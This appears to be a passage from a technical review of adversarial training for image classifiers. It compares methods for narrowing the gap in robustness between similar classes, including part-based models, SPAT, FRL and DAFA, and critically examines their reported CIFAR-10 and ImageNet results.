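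Even this gain was an artefact of the test. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a network trained with this loss, its robust accuracy was 0%, not the reported 31.4%. The version of PGD that uses cross-entropy barely affected the network, leaving its accuracy at 89.5%, but the version that uses a ratio of score differences reduced it to 0%.

Pang and colleagues also combined their loss with adversarial training and reported 55.0% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 43.5%. A network with plain adversarial training scored 44.0% under AutoAttack and had higher clean accuracy (87.1% against 80.9%). The two networks may differ in other ways, but there is no sign that equal spacing made adversarial training more effective.

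Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, come closest to a direct test of a classifier without shared features. They divide the features of the last layer into blocks, one for each class, and penalise any activity outside the block of the true class:

$$L_{\text{CCAR}} = \frac{1}{|O_y|}\sum_{j \in O_y} h_j^2$$

Here $h_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and $O_y$ is the set of features outside the block of class $y$. The penalty discourages a "legs" feature that is active for both horses and camels.

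Clean accuracy was higher than with ordinary training, at 75.7% against 74.5% on CIFAR-100 and 80.6% against 77.6% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. This is consistent with the argument that discarding shared features discards evidence, because the penalty applies only to the last layer of features. Earlier layers can still detect legs and pass the result on to both the horse block and the camel block. The separation was also incomplete. With 100 classes and 512 features, each class has a block of 5, so about 99% of the features should be inactive for any one image, but only about 58% were on CIFAR-100.

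The network with the separation did better than the ordinary one under random noise and single-step attacks, but the two did about equally well under a stronger attack, 20 steps of PGD. Samanta and colleagues prove that an attacker must move the features at least a certain distance to change the answer, but the proof doesn't limit how far a small change in pixels can move them. They didn't use adversarial training or report results for individual classes, so the effect on the class gap is unknown.

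Training a classifier to reflect the similarity between classes looks more promising than training it to ignore that similarity. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) approximates each trained network by a single table of weights and finds that robust networks group classes according to their natural hierarchy, with related classes close together. Strengthening this grouping during training made the networks more robust. This result concerns overall robustness and doesn't show that similar classes became harder to confuse with each other.

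## Can a classifier learn finer features that tell similar classes apart?

A classifier can learn finer features that separate similar classes, but the published tests don't show that this narrows the class gap. For example, it would keep the features that horses and camels share, which help rule out trucks, and add details that only one of them has, such as a hump or a mane. Methods built on this idea have raised average accuracy, mostly on clean images. Their gains under strong attacks are small, and researchers report averages instead of results for the weakest classes.

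### What does a finer feature have to do?

A feature helps only if it differs between the two classes and the difference survives the permitted perturbation. The earlier bell curves for a close pair show why both conditions matter. Suppose one measurement separates horses from camels, with the boundary 1.5 standard deviations from each class's average, and the attacker can shift the measurement by 1 standard deviation. We then add a second, independent measurement that separates the classes equally well. The table compares the case where this second measurement is hard to change with the case where it is easy to change.

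| Measurements used | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| First, plus a detail the attacker can move by 0.5 | 2.2% | 13.2% |
| First, plus a detail the attacker can move by 2 | 1.7% | 50% |

In the middle row, the classifier gives the two measurements the weights that work best under attack. In the bottom row, it weights them equally, as ordinary training would. The fragile detail gives the lowest error on clean images, but under attack the classifier does no better than guessing. Adversarial training would ignore that detail, giving the same results as the top row.

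A small detail may be robust to attack if it has high contrast. Suppose a feature compares the average brightness of a horse's mane with that of the neck beside it. At a limit of 8/255, the attacker can lighten one area by 8 steps and darken the other by 8, so the difference changes by at most 16 steps, however few pixels the areas contain. A black mane on a light brown neck has much more contrast than that, while a subtle difference in fur texture may have less. This calculation is simplified, though, because a real network may not measure the mane so directly, and its layers can amplify small changes in pixels.

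### Pushing apart the beaks of similar birds

Birds are a good test of the proposal because many species differ only in details. In *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features* (2020), Nakka and Salzmann examined how attacks fool networks that identify bird species. They used PGD to attack four photographs of black-footed albatrosses. One network labelled all four as another species of albatross, relying mainly on the beak, which looks similar in both species. A second network gave various wrong answers, relying on the background in two cases.

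Nakka and Salzmann concluded that matching regions of different species lie too close together in feature space, and that networks pay too much attention to the background. Their method addresses both problems:

1. A network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and computes a list of features for each cell.
2. An attention module gives each cell a weight, which should be high for a beak and low for water.
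3. The network learns several part prototypes for each class. Each is a list of features that stands for a typical detail of that species. (These are different from the class prototypes in the last layer.)
4. The network compares each cell with each part prototype, multiplies the similarity by the cell's attention weight, and keeps the best match for each prototype. The class scores depend on these matches.
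5. Training pulls important cells towards the nearest part prototype of their own class and pushes them away from the nearest one of any other class.

The last step uses two losses:

$$L_{\text{pull}} = \sum_t a_t \min_{p \in P_y} \|x_t - p\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{push}} = -\sum_t a_t \min_{p \notin P_y} \|x_t - p\|^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of features for cell $t$, $a_t$ is its attention weight, and $P_y$ is the set of part prototypes for the true class. The second loss takes a minimum, so it always pushes features away from the most similar part in another class. For example, the features of an albatross's beak move away from those of the most similar beak of another species. In the full method, both losses also use attention maps from other photographs. In practice this tends to gather the background cells of a class around one prototype, which then hardly affects the scores.

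The table gives accuracy in percent on 200 bird species, using a VGG-16 network. The attack is 10 steps of PGD at 8/255. The attention network predicts using only the attention module, while the prototype network uses the part prototypes.

| Network | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, PGD | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network | 78.0 | 11.7 | 54.9 | 16.9 |
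| Attention network, new method | 80.4 | 21.8 | 63.1 | 28.0 |
| Prototype network | 69.0 | 0.0 | 60.1 | 10.3 |
| Prototype network, new method | 73.2 | 30.1 | 63.0 | 28.6 |

On 196 types of car, the new method raised the prototype network's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 32.9% without adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.8%.

The results without adversarial training almost certainly overstate robustness. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one who reuses adversarial examples made for another network. But reused examples lowered the new prototype network's accuracy on birds to 15.4%, while PGD with full access lowered it only to 30.1%. PGD must have missed many adversarial examples, so the true robust accuracy is at most 15.4%. For the attention network, accuracy on reused examples was 12.9% with the new method and 9.6% without it, a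 gain of about 3 points instead of 10.

The results with adversarial training are more credible because the reused examples in those tests were much weaker than PGD, as they should be. The new method improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. But Nakka and Salzmann trained with single-step attacks, which take less compute, and they didn't test the networks with AutoAttack.

They also tested the two losses separately, without adversarial training. The prototype network's accuracy under PGD was 13.8% with neither loss, 0% with only the push, 18.7% with only the pull and 30.1% with both. Pushing similar classes apart therefore helped only when training also gathered each class around its prototypes. In the earlier experiments with fixed class centres, gathering each class also mattered more than the spacing between classes.

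### Giving similar pairs more weight

Hou and colleagues' self-paced adversarial training (SPAT) gives pairs of similar classes more weight during training, to encourage the network to learn features that separate them. It doesn't specify which features those should be. They based the method on their analysis of gradients, which suggested that untargeted attacks mostly push images towards similar classes.

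Like TRADES, SPAT has one loss for accuracy and another for stability under attack. Let $\cos\theta_j$ be the cosine between an image's features and the prototype of class $j$. The accuracy loss for true class $y$ is

$$L_{\text{acc}} = -\log \frac{e^{s\,g_y\cos\theta_y}}{e^{s\,g_y\cos\theta_y} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\,g_j\cos\theta_j}}$$

$$g_y = 1 - \cos\theta_y + \beta, \qquad g_j = \cos\theta_j + \beta \quad (j \neq y)$$

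where $s$ is a fixed scale, 5 by default, and $\beta$ is a small constant, 0.2 by default. Without the multipliers $g$, this would be cross-entropy with features and prototypes of fixed length. A wrong class gets a larger multiplier when its prototype is more similar to the image. The method is "self-paced" because the multipliers change as the network learns.

Suppose a horse image has a cosine of 0.7 with the horse prototype, 0.5 with camel and 0 with truck. The multipliers are then 0.5 for horse, 0.7 for camel and 0.2 for truck. Without them, horse would score 3.5 and camel 2.5. With them, both score 1.75. The loss is therefore computed as if horse and camel were tied, even though the network would classify the image correctly. If we hold the multipliers fixed, the pressure to move the features away from camel rises by about a fifth, and the pressure to move them away from truck falls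 by about a quarter.

The second loss compares the probabilities $f_j(x)$ for the clean image with the probabilities $f_j(x')$ for the attacked one:

$$L_{\text{rob}} = \alpha \sum_j f_j(x)\log\frac{f_j(x)}{f_j(x')} + \sum_j \left[f_j(x)\log\frac{f_j(x)}{f_j(x')}\right]^2$$

The first sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. When an attack moves probability from horse to camel, the horse term is positive and the camel term is negative, so they partly cancel. The second sum squares each term, so it penalises both changes.

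On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues compared SPAT with TRADES using a ResNet-18 and a limit of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | TRADES | SPAT | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 82.1 | 84.1 | 2.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.8 | 58.3 | 6.5 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 50.2 | 58.1 | 7.9 |
| AutoAttack | 47.3 | 48.1 | 0.8 |

Most of SPAT's apparent advantage disappears under AutoAttack, so PGD overstated its robustness. Extra PGD steps hardly strengthened the attack, so the problem was probably PGD's loss. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses differences between scores instead of cross-entropy, lowered SPAT's accuracy to 50.6%, compared with 50.0% for TRADES.

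The remaining 0.8-point advantage may be real, but it is small, and results vary between training runs. Hou and colleagues report a standard deviation of usually less than 0.5 points. Their AutoAttack results also look slightly unreliable, because Mądry's method scored 46.9% under AutoAttack but 45.7% under 100 steps of PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger test. The gain in clean accuracy doesn't depend on any attack, so SPAT still seems to be a modest improvement on average.

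It's unclear how much of this improvement comes from the extra weight on similar pairs. Removing the multipliers from the accuracy loss lowered accuracy under PGD by only 0.8 points, from 59.6% to 58.7%. Replacing the second loss as well lowered it to 54.6%. Hou and colleagues ran these comparisons only with 20-step PGD, so they don't show which parts of the method help under AutoAttack.

There is also little evidence about specific pairs. SPAT reduced the share of attacked dog images that the network labelled as cats from almost half to 30.6%, but the comparison network had no adversarial training, so plain adversarial training might have had the same effect. The main text of Hou and colleagues' paper gives no robust accuracy for individual classes.

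### Are fine details the easiest to erase?

Fine details could be exactly what an attacker can change most easily. In 2022, Shafiee and Elhamifar, in *Zero-Shot Attribute Attacks on Fine-Grained Recognition Models*, built an attack out of such details. They used datasets that describe each class by a list of attributes. The bird dataset has 312 of them, such as "red bill". The attack learns one perturbation $u_a$ for each attribute $a$ and adds them up to make a perturbation for class $c$:

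$$e_c = \sum_a \omega^c_a\, u_a$$

The weight $\omega^c_a$ depends on how the attribute relates to the class. The attacker can then add the same pattern $e_c$ to every image of that class. Shafiee and Elhamifar tested the attack on models that recognize birds, other animals and scenes. It fooled the models more often than earlier attacks that used a single pattern for all classes, even with a perturbation half as large.

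This suggests the details these models use are easy to disturb. But Shafiee and Elhamifar retrained published models to match their original accuracy, which doesn't require robustness. Adversarial training might lead a network to use details that are harder to disturb, such as the shape of a bird's bill instead of its colour.

Wei and colleagues compared an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at its most robust with the same network at the end of training, after it had started to rely less on shared features. For several attacked images, they made saliency maps, which highlight the regions that contribute most to a class's score. On an automobile, the more robust version used most of the car, including the wheels, while the later version used only the rounded roof. The later version also relied on a horse's mane, a deer's antlers and a frog's eyes, and it misclassified all of these images.

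These maps show the danger of relying on distinctive details alone. The later network used the mane instead of the rest of the horse, whereas the proposal is to use both, so the maps don't show that distinctive details are harmful. Wei and colleagues also chose images that the earlier network classified correctly and the later one didn't, so the maps illustrate their explanation but don't test it.

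Another result from Wei and colleagues suggests that distinctive details become less useful under attack. Ordinary networks relied less on features shared between classes than adversarially trained networks did at their most robust. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they tested the ordinary networks on clean images and the adversarially trained ones on attacked images.

Learning only robust features, which remain useful under attack, might not remove the imbalance between classes. Benz and colleagues generated two versions of a training set and trained a ResNet-18 on each. One version, made with an adversarially trained network, contained mainly robust features. The other, made with an ordinary network, contained mainly non-robust features, which help to classify clean images but are easy for an attacker to change. Accuracy differed between classes in both cases, and Benz and colleagues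 concluded that the robustness of the features has little influence on the imbalance.

Cats and dogs may therefore resemble each other in their robust features as well as their fragile ones. Replacing fragile features with robust ones would then leave them hard to tell apart, unless the new features also differed between the two. But the test measured only ordinary accuracy, so it doesn't show how large the class gap would be under attack.

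### Recognising objects by their parts

A more direct way to teach finer features is to label the parts of objects in the training images. In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022) built a classifier with two stages. The first maps which pixels belong to which part, such as a head or a foot. The second, a small network, predicts the class from a coarse version of this map alone. They trained both stages together and included attacked images in the training.

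The part-based classifier improved most on clean images. On Part-ImageNet, a set of photographs with labelled parts, its clean accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 74.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 with adversarial training. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, its accuracy was 39.4%, compared with 37.7% for the ResNet-50. On a task that separates people from vehicles, clean accuracy rose from 79.5% to 94.8%, and robust accuracy from 68.4% to 70.2%.

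Sitawarin and colleagues then trained the same two-stage classifier on Part-ImageNet without the part labels. It reached 76.9% clean accuracy and 39.6% robust accuracy, so the labels added almost 9 points on clean images and nothing under attack. When they labelled only the outline of the whole object, the classifier reached up to 83.5% clean and 39.2% robust accuracy, nearly as good as with part labels.

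Part labels may improve robustness more than this comparison suggests, because the researchers chose settings to roughly match the ResNet-50's robust accuracy. A different setting might have increased robustness but lowered clean accuracy somewhat. With TRADES, for example, a part-based classifier and a ResNet-50 both had 83.4% clean accuracy, but the part-based classifier had 38.0% robust accuracy, compared with 31.2% for the ResNet-50. Sitawarin and colleagues didn't say how much of that difference comes from the labels.

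They also found that a successful attack usually leaves the shapes in the map of parts intact but changes the class that each part seems to belong to. A dog's head, for instance, might keep its outline but become a bird's head on the map. If this is typical, a hump should be more useful than the texture of a muzzle, because a hump changes the animal's outline.

The version of Part-ImageNet that Sitawarin and colleagues used can't be used to test that idea, because they merged 158 ImageNet classes into 11 broad ones, such as "quadruped" and "reptile". Similar four-legged animals count as one class, so the classifier never has to tell them apart.

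Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, kept 125 separate ImageNet classes. Their model, ROCK, marks the parts of an object, then scores each class using rules about which parts should touch, such as a bird's head and torso. On adversarial examples made for an ordinary ResNet-50, ROCK had 33.9% accuracy, while two other ordinary networks had 9.3% and 12.0%.

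This kind of test is fairly weak, because the attacker didn't design the examples for ROCK. Rules about connections also can't separate animals whose parts connect in the same way. Cats and dogs both have a head attached to a torso, so ROCK still depends on its first stage to tell a cat's head from a dog's, and an attacker can target that stage.

In *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) later warned that ROCK may be less robust than it looks, because PGD can't compute gradients through its rules. Their new method avoids this problem and covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Annotators outlined the parts in 100 images per class, which took about 8,000 hours, and a separate network then labelled the parts in the remaining training images. During adversarial training, extra layers learn to predict the parts from the classifier's internal features. The researchers remove these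 layers afterwards, so the finished classifier is an ordinary ResNet-50.

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose from 38.1% to 39.1%, and clean accuracy rose from 67.1% to 67.8%. The gain under attack is small given how detailed the labels are, and it is about as large as the sampling error on the 10,000 test images. It is probably real, though, because accuracy also rose by 1.0 to 2.7 points under three other kinds of attack.

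### Does a higher average mean a smaller gap?

SPAT beats TRADES by 0.8 points on average under AutoAttack, but this doesn't show whether cat and the other weak classes benefited, because the average can rise whether the gap between classes shrinks or grows.

Average accuracy tells us more about similar classes on the bird dataset, where many species have a close lookalike. When Nakka and Salzmann combined their method with adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose by 11 points for the attention network and 18 for the prototype network. This is the best sign so far that finer features can protect similar classes as a group. But the attack was fairly weak, and the result doesn't show whether the hardest species to tell apart gained more or less than the rest.

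ImageNet also has many similar classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Li and colleagues tested their new method on ten images per class. That is too few to measure the robustness of a single breed, but enough to compare dog breeds as a group with classes that have no close lookalike. However, they report only averages over all classes.

The question is harder to answer because researchers have measured the class gap mostly on CIFAR-10, where a muzzle covers only a few pixels and there is little fine detail to learn. Sitawarin and colleagues avoided CIFAR-10 partly for this reason. Researchers who teach networks finer features use larger photographs, but they haven't measured the gap on them. A direct test would be to train classifiers with and without part labels on sharp photographs of similar and dissimilar animals, then compare each class's accuracy under AutoAttack.

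## What does it cost to protect the vulnerable classes during training?

On CIFAR-10, training can now protect the weakest class with little loss of average accuracy. The best methods raise that class's robust accuracy from a little over 20% to between 30% and 35%, and average clean and robust accuracy usually change by about a point or less. Older methods lost more accuracy because they narrowed the class gap partly by lowering accuracy on the strong classes. None of the methods closes the gap, and on datasets with 100 or more classes, robust accuracy on the weakest classes stays close to zero.

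### Counting mistakes on weak classes more heavily

Adversarial training minimises an average loss, so the simplest remedy is to give weak classes more weight in that average. Benz and colleagues start with a weight of 1 for every class. After each pass through the training set, they add 0.05 to the weight of any class whose accuracy is at or below the average, and subtract 0.05 from the rest.

This halved the gap between the average and the weakest class, but substantially lowered average accuracy. Under attack, the weakest class went from more than 30 points below the average to about 15 points below. (Benz and colleagues don't specify the attack.) Cat's robust accuracy rose by about 7 points, while the average fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so more than half of the narrowing came from the lower average. The other nine classes must have lost about 10 points each on average. Average clean accuracy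 also fell, from 78.9% to 75%.

They also tried to protect only the cat class, using ordinary training and a fixed weight. The table gives clean accuracy in percent. The last column is calculated from the other two accuracies.

| Weight on cat | Cat | All classes | Other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7 | 92.9 | 93.9 |
| 10 | 84.1 | 90.8 | 91.5 |
| 20 | 84.6 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| 50 | 93.1 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
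| 100 | 97.0 | 60.9 | 56.9 |

With a weight of 100, training penalizes the network 100 times as heavily for missing a cat as for labelling some other image a cat, which favours answering "cat" whenever there is any doubt. A program that labelled every image a cat would get 100% on cat and 10% overall. High accuracy on one class is therefore easy to get, and it means little unless the accuracy on the other classes is reported too.

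Benz and colleagues also used the values in the confusion matrix as a penalty during training. The penalty either reduced overall accuracy substantially or did little to reduce the imbalance.

### Why weights alone don't equalise robustness

Fair Robust Learning (FRL), the method of Xu and colleagues, sets a limit on how far any class may fall behind. It limits clean errors and boundary errors (those that only an attack causes) separately:

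$$\min_f R_{\text{rob}}(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{cases} R_{\text{nat}}(f,i) - R_{\text{nat}}(f) \le \tau_1\\ R_{\text{bndy}}(f,i) - R_{\text{bndy}}(f) \le \tau_2\end{cases}\quad\text{for every class } i$$

Here $R_{\text{nat}}(f,i)$ and $R_{\text{bndy}}(f,i)$ are the clean and boundary error rates of class $i$, and the same symbols without $i$ are averages over all classes. The tolerances $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are 5 or 7 percentage points.

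Training starts from a network that is already robust. Xu and colleagues set aside 300 training images per class and use them to measure both error rates for each class. If either rate exceeds a tolerance, they increase the weight on that kind of error for that class, in proportion to the excess. They then train with the new weights and measure again.

The weights reduced clean errors in the weak classes but hardly reduced boundary errors. To find out why, Xu and colleagues raised the weight on boundary errors for deer alone, up to 4.5 times that of the other classes. This lowered the boundary error for deer but raised its clean error.

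Suppose that out of 100 deer images, the network gets 20 wrong without an attack (the clean error) and another 50 wrong only under attack (the boundary error). If training makes the network label 15 of those 50 as horses with or without an attack, the boundary error falls from 50 to 35. But the clean error rises from 20 to 35, and the network still gets 70 images wrong under attack. This can happen because the boundary term, as in TRADES, rewards a stable answer even if it is wrong.

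FRL also increases the training radius, up to 16/255, for classes with a high boundary error. When Xu and colleagues increased the radius for the deer class to as much as 2.5 times the original, its boundary error and robust error fell and its clean error didn't rise. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in percent, with FRL's tolerance set to 5 points and PGD attacks at 8/255.

| Training | Clean, average | Robust, average | Robust, weakest class | Highest boundary error |
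|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 84.5 | 43.6 | 17.3 | 55.9 |
| TRADES, penalty weight 6 | 80.4 | 50.7 | 22.4 | 49.5 |
| FRL, weights only | 84.0 | 42.4 | 26.7 | 54.2 |
| FRL, radius only | 83.1 | 48.1 | 24.5 | 50.6 |
| FRL, weights and radius | 83.0 | 47.3 | 30.5 | 44.5 |

Whether FRL lowers average robust accuracy depends on the baseline. Compared with PGD adversarial training, the full method raises robust accuracy by 13.2 points for the weakest class and 3.7 points on average, but lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Compared with TRADES, it raises the weakest class's robust accuracy by 8.1 points but lowers the average by 3.4. FRL was set to keep each class's clean and boundary errors no more than 5 points above the average, but on test images the highest clean error is 9.8 points above and the highest boundary error is 8.8 points above.

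On SVHN, the full FRL method improved average accuracy as well as protecting the weakest class. Compared with PGD adversarial training, it raised average clean accuracy from 90.6% to 92.3%, average robust accuracy from 53.6% to 56.1%, and the weakest class's robust accuracy from 26.3% to 36.0%. Some of this gain may come from extra training, since FRL starts from a network that has already been trained.

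### Moving weight between similar classes

FRL helps weak classes but harms all the others. DAFA, by Lee and colleagues, gives a weak class more weight and takes most of that weight from the classes it resembles, since they theorise that close neighbours make a class weak.

Modelling three classes as bell curves shows why it matters where the weight comes from. Suppose a weak class A has one close neighbour, B, and one distant neighbour, C. The boundary between A and B is 1 standard deviation from each of their centres, and the boundary between A and C is 2 standard deviations from each of theirs. Moving either boundary 0.3 standard deviations away from A means that more of A's images are classified correctly and fewer of the neighbour's are.

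| | Boundary with B | Boundary with C |
|---|---|---|
| A's errors at this boundary | 15.9% → 9.7% | 2.3% → 1.1% |
| Neighbour's errors at this boundary | 15.9% → 24.2% | 2.3% → 4.5% |
| Points the neighbour loses for each point A gains | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The boundary with B is the better one to move because A can gain much more there, and less accuracy is lost for each point A gains. But B still loses more than A gains, because a boundary halfway between two equally spread classes already gives the fewest errors. In this example, protecting the weak class therefore always lowers average accuracy. A real network's boundaries may not start in the best place for new images, so moving them could improve both the weak class's accuracy and the average.

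DAFA measures similarity by the network's own uncertainty. Let $p_i(j)$ be the average probability that the network gives class $j$ on attacked images of class $i$. A class is harder than another if the network gives it a lower probability on its own images, so $i$ is harder than $j$ if $p_i(i) < p_j(j)$. For each pair of classes, DAFA moves some weight from the easier class to the harder one:

$$W_i = 1 + \lambda\Big[\sum_{j \text{ easier than } i} p_i(j)\,p_j(j)\;-\sum_{j \text{ harder than } i} p_j(i)\,p_i(i)\Big]$$

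The setting $\lambda$ controls the total weight moved. A pair's share is large if the network often mistakes the harder class for the easier one. For example, suppose the average probabilities are as follows.

| Attacked images of | Horse | Camel | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Camel | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Truck | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Horse is the hardest class and truck the easiest. With $\lambda = 1$, a weight of $0.45 \times 0.60 = 0.27$ moves from camel to horse, and $0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.045$ moves from truck to each of the other two classes. The final weights are 1.315 for horse, 0.775 for camel and 0.910 for truck. Camel ends up with the lowest weight, even though it is much harder than truck, because horses are misclassified as camels. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a transfer like this can make a different class the weakest.

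The weights then enter the TRADES loss in two places:

$$L = W_y\,L_{\text{CE}}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le W_y\varepsilon} \text{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big)$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs before and after the attack. The penalty weight $\beta$ corresponds to $1/\lambda$ in the original TRADES formula. A class weight above 1 increases the penalty for clean mistakes on that class and enlarges its training radius. In the example, a standard radius of 8/255 becomes 10.5/255 for horse, 6.2/255 for camel and 7.3/255 for truck. Lee and colleagues calculate the class weights only once, after 70 of 110 epochs, so the method adds very little computation.

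On CIFAR-10, DAFA raised the weakest class's robust accuracy from 21.3% to 30.5%, while average robust accuracy fell from 49.8% to 49.1% and clean accuracy from 82.0% to 81.6%. These losses grow with the amount of weight moved, as the next table shows.

| $\lambda$ | Clean, average | Robust, average | Robust, weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TRADES) | 82.0 | 49.8 | 21.3 |
| 0.5 | 82.1 | 49.5 | 26.1 |
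| 1.0 | 81.6 | 49.1 | 30.5 |
| 1.5 | 80.9 | 48.4 | 32.0 |
| 2.0 | 79.8 | 47.4 | 29.3 |

Raising the weakest class by the first 5 points lowers average robust accuracy by 0.3 points. Going from 1.0 to 1.5 lowers the average by 0.7 points and raises the weakest class by only 1.5. Above 1.5, both get worse, perhaps because the classes whose weight was reduced have become the weakest.

Protecting the vulnerable classes reduces accuracy less than making the whole network more robust. Raising the TRADES penalty from 1 to 6 lifted the weakest class by 5.3 points and the average by 6.1, but lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points. Using a larger network, WideResNet-28, with plain TRADES raised the weakest class to only 26.2%. Adding DAFA raised that class to 34.2% and lowered the network's average from 54.0% to 53.0%.

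It is less certain that DAFA works because of similarity. When Lee and colleagues measured similarity from the network's features, the weakest class reached 29.6%, almost the same as when they used its probabilities. But they didn't test a version that moves the same amount of weight without regard to similarity, which would show how much the choice of donor matters.

### When does a larger radius help a weak class?

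Xu and colleagues found that a larger radius reduced boundary errors more than weights did. Lee and colleagues tested the two halves of DAFA separately and found almost the reverse. The table gives average robust accuracy, then the weakest class's robust accuracy, in percent.

| Part of DAFA used | With TRADES | With PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 49.8 / 21.3 | 48.7 / 18.3 |
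| Loss weights only | 49.4 / 28.1 | 48.5 / 25.5 |
| Training radius only | 49.5 / 23.6 | 48.9 / 15.2 |
| Both | 49.1 / 30.5 | 48.0 / 21.8 |

DAFA's weights probably did better here because they apply to a different part of the loss. In the experiment with deer, Xu and colleagues increased the weight on boundary errors, which training can reduce by making wrong answers stable. With TRADES, DAFA weights the cross-entropy loss on clean images, which falls only if the network gives the correct class a higher probability.

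The large radius helps with TRADES but harms the weakest class with PGD adversarial training, where that class's clean accuracy also drops from 64.6% to 54.9%. Lee and colleagues suggest this happens because PGD adversarial training uses only attacked images. With a large radius, those images lie far from the originals, and the model can assign the region around the originals to a third class. TRADES also trains on the clean images, which keeps that region in the right class.

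Two further results support this explanation. When bird and cat were the only classes, so that no third class could intrude, the class with the larger radius did better even with PGD adversarial training. When Lee and colleagues trained on random points between each clean image and its attacked version, the larger radius raised the weakest class by about 2 points instead of lowering it. The same explanation may also account for why cat became weaker when Ma and colleagues enlarged the radius for every class.

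### Which methods lift the weak class, and which pull down the strong ones?

Lee and colleagues compared DAFA with FRL and three other methods, all of which start from TRADES:

- CFA adjusts the attack strength and other training settings for each class. It also averages the network's weights over the course of training, in a way that takes the weakest class into account.
- BAT tries to balance how hard it is to attack each class and how often attacks lead to each class.
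- WAT uses a separate set of images to find the weakest classes and updates the loss weights to favour them.

The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under adaptive auto attack, which is designed for reliable evaluation. Each figure is an average over 15 saved versions of a network, usually from three training runs. The last column shows how the average accuracy on the other nine classes differs from that of TRADES.

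| Method | Clean, average | Clean, weakest class | Robust, average | Robust, weakest class | Change in the other nine, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.0 | 65.7 | 49.8 | 21.3 | – |
| FRL | 83.0 | 71.9 | 44.7 | 25.8 | −6.2 |
| CFA | 79.8 | 65.2 | 50.8 | 27.6 | +0.4 |
| BAT | 87.2 | 74.0 | 45.9 | 17.8 | −4.0 |
| WAT | 81.0 | 70.6 | 46.3 | 28.6 | −4.7 |
| DAFA | 81.6 | 67.9 | 49.1 | 30.5 | −1.9 |

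WAT has the smallest class gap of the six methods. Its weakest class is 17.8 points below its average, compared with 18.5 for DAFA and 28.5 for TRADES. But a third of WAT's improvement over TRADES comes from a lower average. FRL narrows the gap almost as much as DAFA does, but more than half of that reduction also comes from a lower average. The weakest class is less robust under WAT and FRL than under DAFA, so an attacker who targets it would have more success against those two methods.

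Treating classes equally on clean images doesn't make them equally robust to attack. BAT has the highest clean accuracy on the weakest class but the lowest robust accuracy.

CFA is the only method in the table that improves the other nine classes as well, but this seems to come from averaging the network's weights. Plain TRADES with ordinary weight averaging also reached an average robust accuracy of 50.6%, with 22.2% for the weakest class. When Lee and colleagues added the same averaging to DAFA, average robust accuracy was again 50.6%, but the weakest class reached 30.0%, about 8 points higher than with TRADES, and clean accuracy was 0.8 points lower.

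### Training for the worst mixture of classes

FRL and DAFA use hand-made rules to turn error rates into weights. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, derive the weights from an optimisation problem instead. Their method, FAAL, adds a second opponent to adversarial training. The first perturbs the images, and the second chooses the mixture of classes on which the network does worst:

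$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q:\,d(U,q)\le\tau}\;\sum_c q_c\;\mathbb{E}_{x \text{ in } c}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, c)\Big]$$

The weight $q_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the mixture, $U$ is the mixture with equal shares, and $d$ measures how far apart two mixtures are. Without the limit $\tau$, the worst mixture would consist entirely of the class with the highest loss, and the other nine would have no weight in training. With $\tau = 0$, all classes have equal weight and the method is the same as ordinary adversarial training.

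FAAL recalculates the class weights for every batch of training images. It compares classes by the margins between their scores, then applies the weights to the cross-entropy loss. These frequent updates keep the weights current as the network changes, but the weights must be rather noisy, because a batch of 128 images contains only about 13 from each CIFAR-10 class.

### Penalising concentrated confusion

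Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, point out a weakness in methods that reweight classes by their training results. The class that does worst on training images isn't always the worst on test images. They found that FRL and FAAL made the training and test rankings of the classes agree even less.

Their alternative is a penalty on the confusion matrix. They set the diagonal to zero, so that only errors remain, and each column then adds up to one class's error rate. The largest column sum is the error rate of the weakest class. Jin and colleagues prove that this worst error on new data is at most

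$$\nu\,\|C\|_2 + \text{a term that depends on the network and the amount of training data}$$

Here $C$ is the confusion matrix on attacked training images, where an image also counts as an error if its margin is below a threshold $\gamma$. The constant $\nu$ is at most the square root of the number of classes. The spectral norm $\|C\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $C$ can stretch a vector.

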